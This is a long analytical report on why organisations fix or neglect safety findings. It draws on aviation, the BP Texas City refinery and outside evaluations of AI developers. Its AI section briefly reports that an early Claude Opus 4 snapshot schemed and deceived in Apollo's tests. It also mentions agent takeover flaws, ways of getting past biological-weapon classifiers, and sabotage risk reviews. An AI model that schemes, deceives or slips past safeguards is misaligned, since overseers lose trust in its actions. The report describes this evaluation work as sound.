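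New accidents may also speed up a rule by supplying evidence. If officials have argued for two years about whether to require a warning device, a crash that the device would have prevented could settle the argument. The agency would then complete the rule even without a general sense of urgency. This explanation is more convincing for rules closely connected to the accident than for cases where problems with pilots speed up a rule about engines.

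Suppose an AI developer receives 12 findings in one week, 9 about hacking and 3 about dangerous viruses. If it behaves like the FAA, its engineers will start designing repairs mostly for hacking, even if one of the virus findings is the most serious. Its managers will push through repairs already waiting for approval, starting with those that need the fewest people to agree. More findings will be closed that month, but many of the closures will come from old, simple repairs that have little to do with the new findings.

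The capacity theory predicts instead that 12 new findings will slow all repairs if engineers are already fully occupied. A developer's records might therefore show an increase in approvals, which need little engineering time, and a delay in repairs that engineers haven't started. The FAA's experience is a better guide to approvals than to repairs, because a completed rule is a decision on paper that airlines still have to carry out.

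Complexity seems to help people remember a failure but hinder them from acting on it. Madsen and Desai found that people keep thinking about complex failures for longer, while Sullivan found that urgency favours simple solutions. An organisation could therefore discuss a complex failure regularly for a year while repeatedly postponing its repair in favour of easier work.

### Near misses that airlines learned from

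Audit findings may include many near misses, which laboratory studies suggest people tend to find reassuring. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, looked for the same tendency in US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. They used a statistical method for event counts that compares each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines could not explain the results.

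Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses in which the possible danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of significant danger. In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen said that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category and people knew that this category had caused accidents before.

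The article describes a Southwest Airlines flight that landed at Burbank, California, in March 2000. The pilots used a steep, fast approach, known as a "slam dunk", which had worked before even though the runway was short for a Boeing 737. This time the aircraft crashed through a 14-foot metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The earlier landings had involved some of the same risk, but they looked like ordinary successes because the aircraft stopped in time.

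Even detailed data do not always show whether a near miss is a warning. In one month at four American airports, no aircraft collided on the taxiways, but equipment recorded 40 occasions when two aircraft were within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Close calls | Interactions between aircraft | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
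| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had by far the most close calls, and Madsen and colleagues ask whether this means that a collision is more likely there or that its staff are skilled at moving aircraft close together. The answer depends partly on the measure used. Memphis had the highest rate of close calls, although a rate based on five events is very uncertain. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it compared products by the number of times a safeguard barely held, because the busiest product will usually have the most such cases.

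If AI developers learn from near misses as airlines do, they may neglect many of them because nothing similar has yet caused a disaster. Aviation has a long history of accidents, so investigators know which kinds of near miss have led to deaths. AI has had few serious accidents from which to learn this. Airlines may still have improved after the less obvious near misses, even though no improvement was detected. Serious accidents are rare even in airline data, so a small improvement would be hard to see. Some of those near misses may also have carried little danger, in which case airlines were right not to change much.

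### When safety and profit are both below target

A firm may recognise a danger and still be unable to pursue safety without hurting another goal. Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable*, studied this conflict in airlines worldwide. They found that less profitable airlines changed their fleets more after an accident, although replacing aircraft usually means selling at a discount and buying at a premium. Their theory predicts that when a firm falls short on several goals and its managers fear for its survival, they prioritise the goal they consider more important for survival.

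One study examined what airlines did after accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. According to INSEAD Knowledge, among airlines with above-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased aircraft sales by 55 percent and the more profitable ones by 29 percent. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50 percent more likely to sell aircraft than the more profitable ones. The less profitable airlines were also most likely to sell when media coverage of their fleets was least favourable, although accident rates had more influence than publicity.

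Aircraft sales are an imperfect measure of attention to safety. An accident can frighten away passengers, and an airline already short of money may sell aircraft to raise cash. A sale also passes the hazard to the buyer, unless the buyer scraps the aircraft or operates it more safely. Top managers decide on fleet changes, and they know what another accident could do to the firm. Greve told INSEAD that people lower down may meanwhile cut costs in ways that slightly reduce safety, and that top managers may replace aircraft partly to compensate. An airline could therefore sell its most distrusted model while its maintenance gets worse.

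The evidence on how profits affect accidents is mixed. INSEAD Knowledge refers to good evidence that safety declines when profits are low, but Madsen's study of profit targets, as reported by Dawn, found the most accidents at airlines close to their targets, not well below them. The findings may differ partly because they use different measures of profit, since an airline with low profits can still be on target if it expected them. Madsen thinks the pattern is quite likely in other industries. In BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, he calls airlines a conservative test because they are so safe and highly regulated.

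The effect of financial trouble on an AI developer would depend on what its managers think could destroy the company. A shortage of money could make them repair safeguards faster if they fear that customers will leave after another incident, or postpone the repairs if they think the company will run out of money unless the next model launches on time. The fear of losing customers may be more natural in aviation than in AI, because airlines have long experience of passengers avoiding aircraft they distrust.

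### Does a worse failure get a stronger response?

The studies give different answers on severity, partly because they compare different things.

| Evidence | How severity enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies of airlines, mines and space launches, as Liu and Triantis summarise them | More and less severe failures | More severe failures gave firms more impetus to learn |
| Haunschild and colleagues | Only serious errors, without a comparison with minor ones | Firms moved toward safety, then drifted back |
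| Madsen and colleagues | Accidents, and near misses with and without obvious danger | Airlines improved only where the danger was obvious |
| Sullivan | The importance of each proposed rule | Importance had no significant relationship with completion |
| Gaba and Greve | Accidents that destroyed an aircraft | Responses to this kind of accident differed with profits |

Severity may matter more for starting work than for finishing it, which would reconcile these results. A crash can make an airline look for dangers it had tolerated, but once a regulator has many proposed rules, their importance has little influence on which rules it finishes first. This interpretation is tentative because Sullivan's results come from a regulator, and a rule's importance differs from the severity of the accident that led to it.

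The near-miss results suggest that firms respond to how severe an event looks, which may differ from how dangerous it was. This difference is hard to see in the drug study because the FDA's refusal to approve a dangerous drug and the withdrawal of a drug can both count as serious errors. A refusal spares the patients who would have taken the drug, while a withdrawal can follow years of injuries. The average response therefore doesn't show whether firms react more strongly to actual harm than to prevented harm.

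People outside a firm usually hear about a crash or a withdrawn drug, and the worse the event, the more journalists, customers and officials are likely to demand a response. In all these comparisons, the apparent effect of severity may therefore partly be the effect of public pressure. An evaluator's private report brings much less of this pressure, even if the danger it describes is just as great. So the effect of severity in accident records may be larger than the effect of a "critical" label on how quickly a developer fixes a problem that only it and the evaluator know about.

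## Case studies of findings that were heeded or ignored

Statistical studies can show that firms leave dangerous problems open, but they rarely show at which stage a particular finding stalled. Accident investigators can find this out by reading a company's emails and budgets and questioning the people who wrote them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents after an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, in March 2005. It found that BP's managers had received serious warnings for three years and had responded to many of them, but mostly with measures that left the danger in place.

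### What BP already knew

The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. A gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into a drum whose vent stack opened straight into the air. It shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the drum.

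According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, managers had identified some of the faults before the restart, but nobody repaired them. These faults were in the level gauge, a sight glass for checking the level by eye, and a pressure valve.

The open stack had been a known hazard for much longer. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe, but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco, which then owned the refinery, replaced this unit's drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own standards called for a safer system, such as a flare that burns off escaping vapour. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. There had also been eight earlier incidents involving the system, and staff had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

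Broader reviews gave managers several chances to see that these were not isolated faults.

| Review | Main finding | Who learned of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of the site, August 2002 | Equipment in poor condition, many inspections overdue, more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years | Site director and executives in London | A repair programme mostly for tanks, docks and utilities |
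| Maintenance assessment, September 2003 | The part of the refinery that later exploded scored below the minimum on 22 of 24 elements | Texas City managers, who carried it out | Workers missed needed repairs before two major accidents |
| Company safety audit, September 2003 | Poor equipment, weak training, and overdue safety actions that nobody chased | Site leader, who noted that many of the problems had come up before | Managers cited measures in the 2005 budget, over a year later |
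| Review of 35 audits across BP, March 2004 | Widespread tolerance of broken safety rules, and little attention to closing audit actions | Head of refining and marketing | Checks on work rules and vehicle safety |
| Survey of safety culture, January 2005 | An "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Site leaders, then two visiting vice-presidents | Site managers asked for $41 million of cut funds back in the 2006 budget |

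The site's business plan of 15 March 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months, and the explosion happened eight days later.

How much BP's board knew is less clear. Claims Journal (2007) reported that Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information. According to the Arizona Daily Star, she also said that BP had shared the reports with executives in London and given them to at least one member of the executive board. The finding had therefore reached people with the power to act, but the company's regular safety reports to its executives and directors left out the refinery's three major accidents in 2004, which would have helped show that the finding was urgent.

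### How the response missed the hazard

The investigators based their explanation on the difference between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one or two people, and process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. A refinery can do well on personal safety and badly on process safety. In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever, while leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

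BP's managers repeatedly responded to findings about process safety with measures for personal safety. The 2003 audit's first recommendation was that leaders stop accepting overdue safety actions and unaddressed major risks, but managers responded by setting up a programme that dealt mostly with workers' behaviour. In 2004 staff reported 48,000 observations of people at work under a separate behavioural programme, which did not usually cover process safety.

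The measures that BP rewarded help explain this. Cost made up 50 percent of the refinery's bonus formula and safety made up 10 percent. The only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate. BP's senior managers considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because the injury rate had improved. The theory of problemistic search predicts this inaction when managers track the wrong measure.

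A change in the refinery's bonus formula was close to a natural experiment on whether incentives affect remediation. The refinery aimed to close 90 percent of its process safety actions on time. It closed 95 percent in 2002 but only 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible said the rate had been falling since BP removed it from the bonus calculation in 2003. By the end of 2004, the site had closed only 33 percent of the actions that followed incident investigations. But the refinery was also under pressure to cut spending in those years and had several breakdowns, so the bonus change may account for only part of the decline.

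The way the 2002 study presented its recommendations may have contributed to the mismatch. Its team asked for $235 million in extra maintenance spending, mostly for infrastructure such as tanks and docks. For the process units, where the refining takes place and where the explosion later happened, the team named no sum and recommended a further study, which nobody carried out. Managers then proposed a five-year, $150 million programme that included no specific request for the process units. In Ocasio's terms, managers received both an issue and an answer for the infrastructure, but only an issue for the process units.

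Managers also accepted some findings on paper. After serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, BP concluded that preventing major accidents requires a specific focus on process safety, and it issued a company-wide process safety standard in 2001. Texas City staff compared the standard with their existing programme and decided that the programme needed no changes.

Repairs could also be hard to confirm. The refinery kept maintenance records mainly for accounting, and they lacked crucial information about why equipment had failed and whether a repair had worked. A manager would have had to ask the people who did the repair or inspect the equipment to find out whether a "closed" fault had been fixed.

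### What competed with the repairs

Money was the most obvious constraint on repairs. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, under Amoco and then BP. After the merger, BP set a target of cutting costs by 25 percent, and in late 2004 its refining executives asked for another 25 percent cut for 2005. Yet the refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other in the company. BP could have afforded more repairs, but it limited what the site could spend.

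Auditors found that the site had a "checkbook mentality", meaning that staff spent the money they had instead of asking for what the risks required. Two managers did resist cuts, which shows that local leaders had some room to do so. The head of the Texas City site argued that the cut for 2005 was too deep and won back less than half of it. The head of another BP refinery had considered the earlier target unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, but the investigators don't report whether that refinery became safer as a result.

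Pressure to meet the schedule also discouraged repairs. Near the end of a maintenance shutdown of a unit in another part of the refinery, workers found a dangerously thin pipe. They restarted the unit without repairing it, and in March 2004 the pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million in damage. BP's own investigators found that people had felt intimidated into meeting the schedule and budget.

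Whether BP deliberately traded safety for money is disputed. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that an independent panel, set up by BP and led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, found no evidence that the company had intentionally skimped on safety to cut costs. The Chemical Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". The two conclusions are partly about different things, because budget cuts can cause an accident even if nobody meant them to reduce safety, and the panel's task did not include finding the root causes of the explosion.

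Total maintenance spending also rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on unplanned shutdowns and breakdowns, so the rise doesn't show that the refinery had enough money. A site in this position can spend more each year and still fall behind on preventive maintenance, because emergencies use up the money and workers needed for it.

Deterrence was weak until after the disaster. OSHA had inspected the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising how likely a catastrophe was. It later found 301 deliberate violations and fined BP $21 million, its largest fine up to then but about 2 percent of the refinery's 2004 profit. The explosion cost BP more than 70 times as much as the fine, so the company had a strong financial reason to prevent it even without a regulator. But managers who underestimate the chance of a disaster will not act on that reason.

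### The same warning at another refinery

A company can also fail to carry a lesson from one site to another, or from one decade to the next. In 2019, after a process upset at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, naphtha, a flammable liquid, began to fill a vessel. BP's investigators recognised signs that this could lead to a catastrophe, but they set no actions to prevent a recurrence. In 2022, naphtha overflowed into the fuel gas system and caused a fatal fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found similarities with the overflow at Texas City 17 years earlier.

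This finding stalled at an unusual point. The investigators had noticed the danger and apparently understood it, but nobody entered an action in the system, so there was nothing to rank, fund or mark as overdue. A measure of how many actions the refinery closed would therefore have missed the problem completely.

By April 2025, recipients had successfully closed 25 of the 26 official recommendations from Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). Many were addressed to OSHA, industry bodies and a trade union, and BP may have carried out its own share in full. But closing a recommendation shows that someone completed the agreed work, which may not cover a similar hazard at another site.

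### When the audit misses the danger

At Texas City, reviewers found many of the most important problems, but elsewhere the audit itself may be at fault. After a huge fire in 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, the UK's safety regulator found that audits there had checked whether a safety system was in place, but not whether it was any good or whether staff were using it. Allford, in *The process safety audit*, compares this with the Baker panel's finding that BP's audits focused on legal compliance instead of safety performance. He thinks companies tend to check whether their practice matches what they say they do, when they should ask whether it is what they ought to do.

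An audit can confirm that an AI safeguard ran without showing that it works. Suppose a company's policy requires a filter to check every request. An auditor could confirm from the logs that the filter ran each time, and the company would pass. But if the filter reads only the opening pages of a document, it would miss a harmful request later in the text. To find this flaw, the auditor would need to test the filter with a harmful request placed deep in a document.

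Allford also summarises criticisms by Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), who studied audits of workplace safety systems in Australia. They found three weaknesses:

- Audits can produce paperwork for its own sake.
- Scores cause problems of their own.
- Some auditors lack independence or competence.

Scores cause problems partly because companies tie rewards to them. A site manager whose bonus depends on the score has a reason to argue about points instead of discussing the hazard. A single number can also hide which problem matters, because a site that loses five points for missing signatures may score the same as one that loses five for a corroded pipe.

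Allford's survey of large multinational companies illustrates how hard it is to keep auditors independent. More than half of the companies used only their own staff from other sites as auditors. These auditors know where to look and bring useful ideas back to their own sites, but they may share the blind spots of the people they audit. One company gave its sites only 24 hours' notice of an audit, which leaves less time to tidy up the records, but short notice does not help if the auditor checks only the records.

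Better audits would probably have helped more at Buncefield than at Texas City. According to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*, the Baker panel recommended that BP set up an effective system for auditing process safety and that an independent monitor report to the board every year for at least five years. The second recommendation is aimed at what happens after the audit. It gives directors information that does not depend on refinery managers, although a monitor can't make the directors spend money.

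### Why some events hold an industry's attention

Competitors may also treat one company's failure as a warning. Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, examined why the US chemical industry paid attention to some environmental events but not others. They compared four pairs of events and measured the industry's public attention by counting articles in the trade magazine *Chemical Week*. Coverage in the *New York Times* was one of their measures of outside attention.

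| Event | Articles in *Chemical Week* within a year | Articles in the *New York Times* within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River, 1969 | 0 | 0 |
| Health hazard at Love Canal, a neighbourhood built on chemical waste, 1978 | 10 | 35 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill, 1979 | 0 | 31 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | 2 | 124 |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | 3 | 31 |
| Earth Day anniversary, 1990 | 6 | 33 |
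| *Silent Spring*, a book on the dangers of pesticides, 1962 | 10 | 21 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book on the limits of economic expansion, 1972 | 1 | 14 |

The physical size of an event did not explain the differences. The two tankers spilled about 10.7 and 10.8 million gallons of oil, but *Chemical Week* covered only the second. General news coverage was not a good guide either, since the *Exxon Valdez* received far more of it than Love Canal but much less attention from the chemical industry.

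Hoffman and Ocasio propose that an industry starts to pay attention to an event either because outsiders hold it responsible or because its own members worry about its image. Local newspapers treated the river fire as an embarrassment for the city of Cleveland and named no chemical company. Love Canal had an obvious culprit, the Hooker chemical company, and journalists soon asked what other companies had done with their waste. Nobody blamed chemical companies for the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but *Chemical Week* discussed whether the industry's products could break up the oil.

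Attention lasted only when insiders and outsiders disagreed about something central to how the industry saw itself. *Silent Spring* and Love Canal both led to such disputes. Chemical companies saw themselves as scientific and beneficial, and in *Silent Spring* a scientist argued that their products were poisoning the food chain. They could dismiss the first Earth Day more easily because they regarded the protesters as uninformed students.

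An industry can devote a great deal of sustained attention to denying a finding instead of remediating the problem. After *Silent Spring*, the chemical company Monsanto published a parody of the book, and another company assigned a leading scientist to defend pesticides in public. Contested events still contributed to change in the longer run, partly through government. Love Canal led to a 1980 law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites.

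The study is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Hoffman and Ocasio developed their hypotheses from the same eight events that support them, and the paired events differ in many ways. The two oil spills, for instance, happened ten years apart, and by 1989 companies were more eager to look environmentally responsible. Coverage in *Chemical Week* also reflects only public attention.

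If the pattern holds for AI, how a finding assigns responsibility could affect how far it spreads. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital. If a report blames the hospital's outdated network, other developers may see no reason to check their own safeguards. If the report instead blames filters that scan only the opening pages of a document, every company with such a filter has a reason to check it, but also a reason to dispute the report.

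### The ignored findings that did no harm

Hoffman and Ocasio deliberately included events that the industry overlooked. Accident investigators can't easily do this because their work starts with a disaster. They search the company's records and usually find warnings that someone failed to act on. They rarely investigate companies that ignored similar warnings but had no accident, so those cases go uncounted.

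Le Coze and Dupré, in *Is It Time, in the Process Industry, to Question the Limits*, quote an observation that the background conditions found before disasters would apply to any modern organisation, successful or not. The work of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel) offers some support. Its consultants reviewed five BP refineries in the United States and reported that staff had ignored dangerously thin pipes and left equipment tests overdue, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* (2007). Only one of the five, Texas City, had exploded. The panel (2007) also said it did not believe such deficiencies were limited to BP.

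As an example with invented numbers, suppose investigators study ten disasters and find an ignored warning before every one. Assume also that ignoring warnings has no effect on safety. If 95 percent of all similar plants have ignored a warning, the chance of this result is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 percent. If only half have, the chance is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.1 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence that ignoring warnings affects safety in the first case and very strong evidence in the second. The investigations alone can't show which case applies.

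Hindsight is a second problem, because investigators who know how an accident happened can pick out the relevant warning from hundreds of others. Le Coze and Dupré use the example of the 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling. Before the accident, the relevant knowledge was spread among engineers, rig workers and several companies, and none of them had the whole picture. Afterward, investigators could explain that gas from the well reached the rig because several barriers failed, including the blowout preventer, a device meant to seal the well. That explanation makes the accident easy to understand, and also makes it look easy to prevent.

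Hindsight can also make an unrelated finding look like a cause. If auditors had listed 50 overdue repairs on a rig, all 50 would look damning after a blowout, even a broken crane that had nothing to do with the release of gas. An investigator has to show how a particular fault contributed to the accident. At Texas City, the faulty level gauge misled the operators while the tower overfilled. There is no such link between the accident and the poor state of the refinery's docks, although it came from the same neglect.

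In 2004 French authorities asked why nobody carried out this kind of investigation before an accident. Le Coze and Dupré answer that standard audits cover an organisation's formal structure, while accidents come from the way people, machines and companies interact. They want safety assessments to draw more on what investigators have learned. Such assessments would still risk false alarms, since a thorough investigator could probably find troubling interactions in most large organisations.

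These objections apply less to the warnings at Texas City than to most. Reviewers wrote in 2002 that they had serious concerns about a major incident, so the investigators didn't have to read the danger into vague remarks. Comparisons made before the explosion also suggest that the refinery was unusually troubled. In 2004 it ranked 79th of 82 in the country for the share of time that its equipment was available to run, and by August of that year it accounted for more than 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process accidents. These figures don't show how many other troubled refineries received similar warnings and had no disaster.

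A fair comparison would start with all serious findings, including the ones staff ignored without consequence, at a group of similar sites. If that is too expensive, researchers could match each site that had an accident with several that did not. People who didn't know which sites had accidents would read the earlier audit files and record how serious each finding was, how hard it was to fix, and whether anyone had fixed it. The files would need to cover the same length of time at every site and leave out anything written after the accident.

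Suppose that 14 of 20 accident sites had left a serious finding open, compared with 24 of 60 sites without an accident. The odds of an open finding would be 14 to 6 in the first group and 24 to 36 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of

(14 / 6) / (24 / 36) = 3.5.

Open findings would then be clearly more common before accidents, even though 40 percent of the safe sites had them too. Poor management could still cause both open findings and accidents, so the researchers would also need to compare sites with similar staff, equipment and budgets.

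There are too few AI developers to match in this way, but a single company could compare its own findings. For each incident described in an earlier finding, it could select several equally severe findings from the same month that led to no incident, and ask outsiders to judge how it had handled each one. If the company had left nearly all of them open, it would learn less from the incident about that particular decision than about how often it had been lucky.

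## What AI developers fixed after outside evaluations

Outsiders have accounts of about ten cases in which an outside evaluator reported a problem and someone later described the response, but they don't have a full list of findings. The developer wrote many of these accounts. Someone else wrote the account of the oldest case, which is still the best evidence that publishing a finding can lead to a fix.

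### Naming companies in public

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii sold the products, Megvii's under the name Face++. All three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, and two misclassified about a third of them. The researchers sent the companies their paper in December 2017 and told them when it would become public. The version that named the companies came out in February 2018.

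*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is each product's error rate on the group it handled worst minus its error rate on the group it handled best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
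| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent out their paper, Microsoft after 189 days, and Face++ after 190. IBM's update came only two weeks after the press named the company, so IBM had probably started work while the finding was still private and publication was approaching.

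The comparison with the unnamed companies is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's product in 2017, so either might have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also chose Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos, like the named companies, knew of the finding. The named companies may have been planning new versions anyway, although IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they released theirs.

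The evidence that the repairs worked is better, because one of the original auditors retested the products on photographs that the companies had never received. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs it assembled itself, but the retest found 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers given with at least 99 percent confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

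Even a verified fix may apply only to the task that was tested. An improvement in guessing gender, for example, doesn't necessarily carry over to matching faces. A later US government study examined 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also names companies, but its AI Safety Index mostly grades their policies and practices. Between the first edition in December 2024 and the second in July 2025, Anthropic's overall grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C and Meta's from F to D. The institute changed its indicators between editions, so part of the rise may come from the method. The Index also has no ungraded companies for comparison. In the second edition,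 OpenAI got credit as the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, but it published the policy after journalists exposed the restrictive agreements it made departing staff sign. There is no good evidence that the Index caused any of these changes.

### Flaws that government testers found

Of the fixes with published repair times, the fastest followed testing by CAISI, the US government's institute. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and CAISI kept testing it after its release in July 2025. CAISI found two security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

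CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but changed its mind after further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. If it had reported the flaws in their first form, engineers might reasonably have given them low priority. Findings tend to stall at several stages, one of which is working out what they mean, and a working demonstration settles that question.

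OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone outside the company retested the fix. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has confirmed that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

The UK's institute, AISI, worked with OpenAI for longer. From May to August 2025, it tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. OpenAI released two products in those months, but the testing was not tied to either launch. AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again. The two met about once a week.

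AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of problems it found. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its rules, and others to retrain the classifiers that detect forbidden content. OpenAI says it assessed and ranked the reports, but it does not say how many problems it fixed or how long each fix took.

OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, getting past all of them took sophisticated methods and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned the account of anyone who tried. AISI publicly welcomed OpenAI's post, so OpenAI is unlikely to have misrepresented its view. Because the same outsiders tested each new version, this case comes much closer to a verified fix than the one-day repair does. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the testers and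 let them read its monitoring programs' reasoning. Criminals would not have that help, so some of the weaknesses were less dangerous in practice than they might sound.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work with both institutes over the preceding year. The institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude, Anthropic's model, before and after release. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses individually, but when the testers found a general way to disguise harmful exchanges, it restructured the safeguards to address that whole class of weakness. It was still working on another of their findings when it published the post.

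The theory of problemistic search predicts such a wide repair mainly after narrower ones have failed, and Anthropic doesn't say whether that had happened. Anthropic also gives no repair times, so we can't tell from this case whether a deep repair takes longer than a patch.

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic released a later version in May and said it had largely dealt with the problem. Anthropic's staff had already noticed similar behaviour in the snapshot, so they might have made the same changes without Apollo's advice.

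### Reviews of companies' own risk studies

Some outside reviewers examine a developer's evidence instead of its product. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI cannot recall it, so the company needed to know before release how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's internal safety committee concluded that even these versions did not reach the level of danger that the company calls High.

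METR (2025) and other outsiders reviewed the method before the release. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as high-urgency. OpenAI says it adopted 9. METR counts 8, plus a high-urgency one that it considers partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

| Subject of the recommendation | High-urgency, adopted | Others, adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full capabilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
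| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

This is the only published case with enough items to compare by urgency. If urgency had made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the urgent items would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. That calculation assumes the recommendations were independent, but they were related. METR also both assigned the urgency labels and judged whether OpenAI had adopted each recommendation, and it may have been more likely to label a recommendation urgent if it expected OpenAI to be able to carry it out.

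One of the urgent items concerned ProtocolQA, a test related to errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts' scores on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so the result could decide whether a later model counted as High. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. Like most of the items OpenAI adopted, this correction made the evidence about a danger more accurate but did not make the model safer.

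The adoption rate also depends on what METR could recommend. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. If METR had seen a problem that needed two months of work, it would have been outside the review and would not appear among the items OpenAI declined. OpenAI's guidelines at first covered safeguards too, but the final version left them out. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge, partly because they may otherwise only validate the approach a company has already chosen.

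OpenAI says it gave reasons for each item it did not adopt. The urgent item that remained open was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, possible threats, safeguards and other factors together. When the study came out without any criteria, METR raised the matter again. OpenAI then said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them, explain its reasoning or say how it had registered them.

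METR's second request is the closest these cases come to the reminder that would test the attention-based view. OpenAI gave a fuller answer but published no criteria, so it had not just forgotten the finding. The company may have wanted to stay free to judge each model individually, or considered the thresholds too sensitive to publish.

OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but it removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The reference was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI responded to the request for criteria, so readers lost some of the evidence about that response.

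Anthropic has let outsiders describe more of what changed between drafts. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appeared. Anthropic resolved many of the original issues by changing its report.

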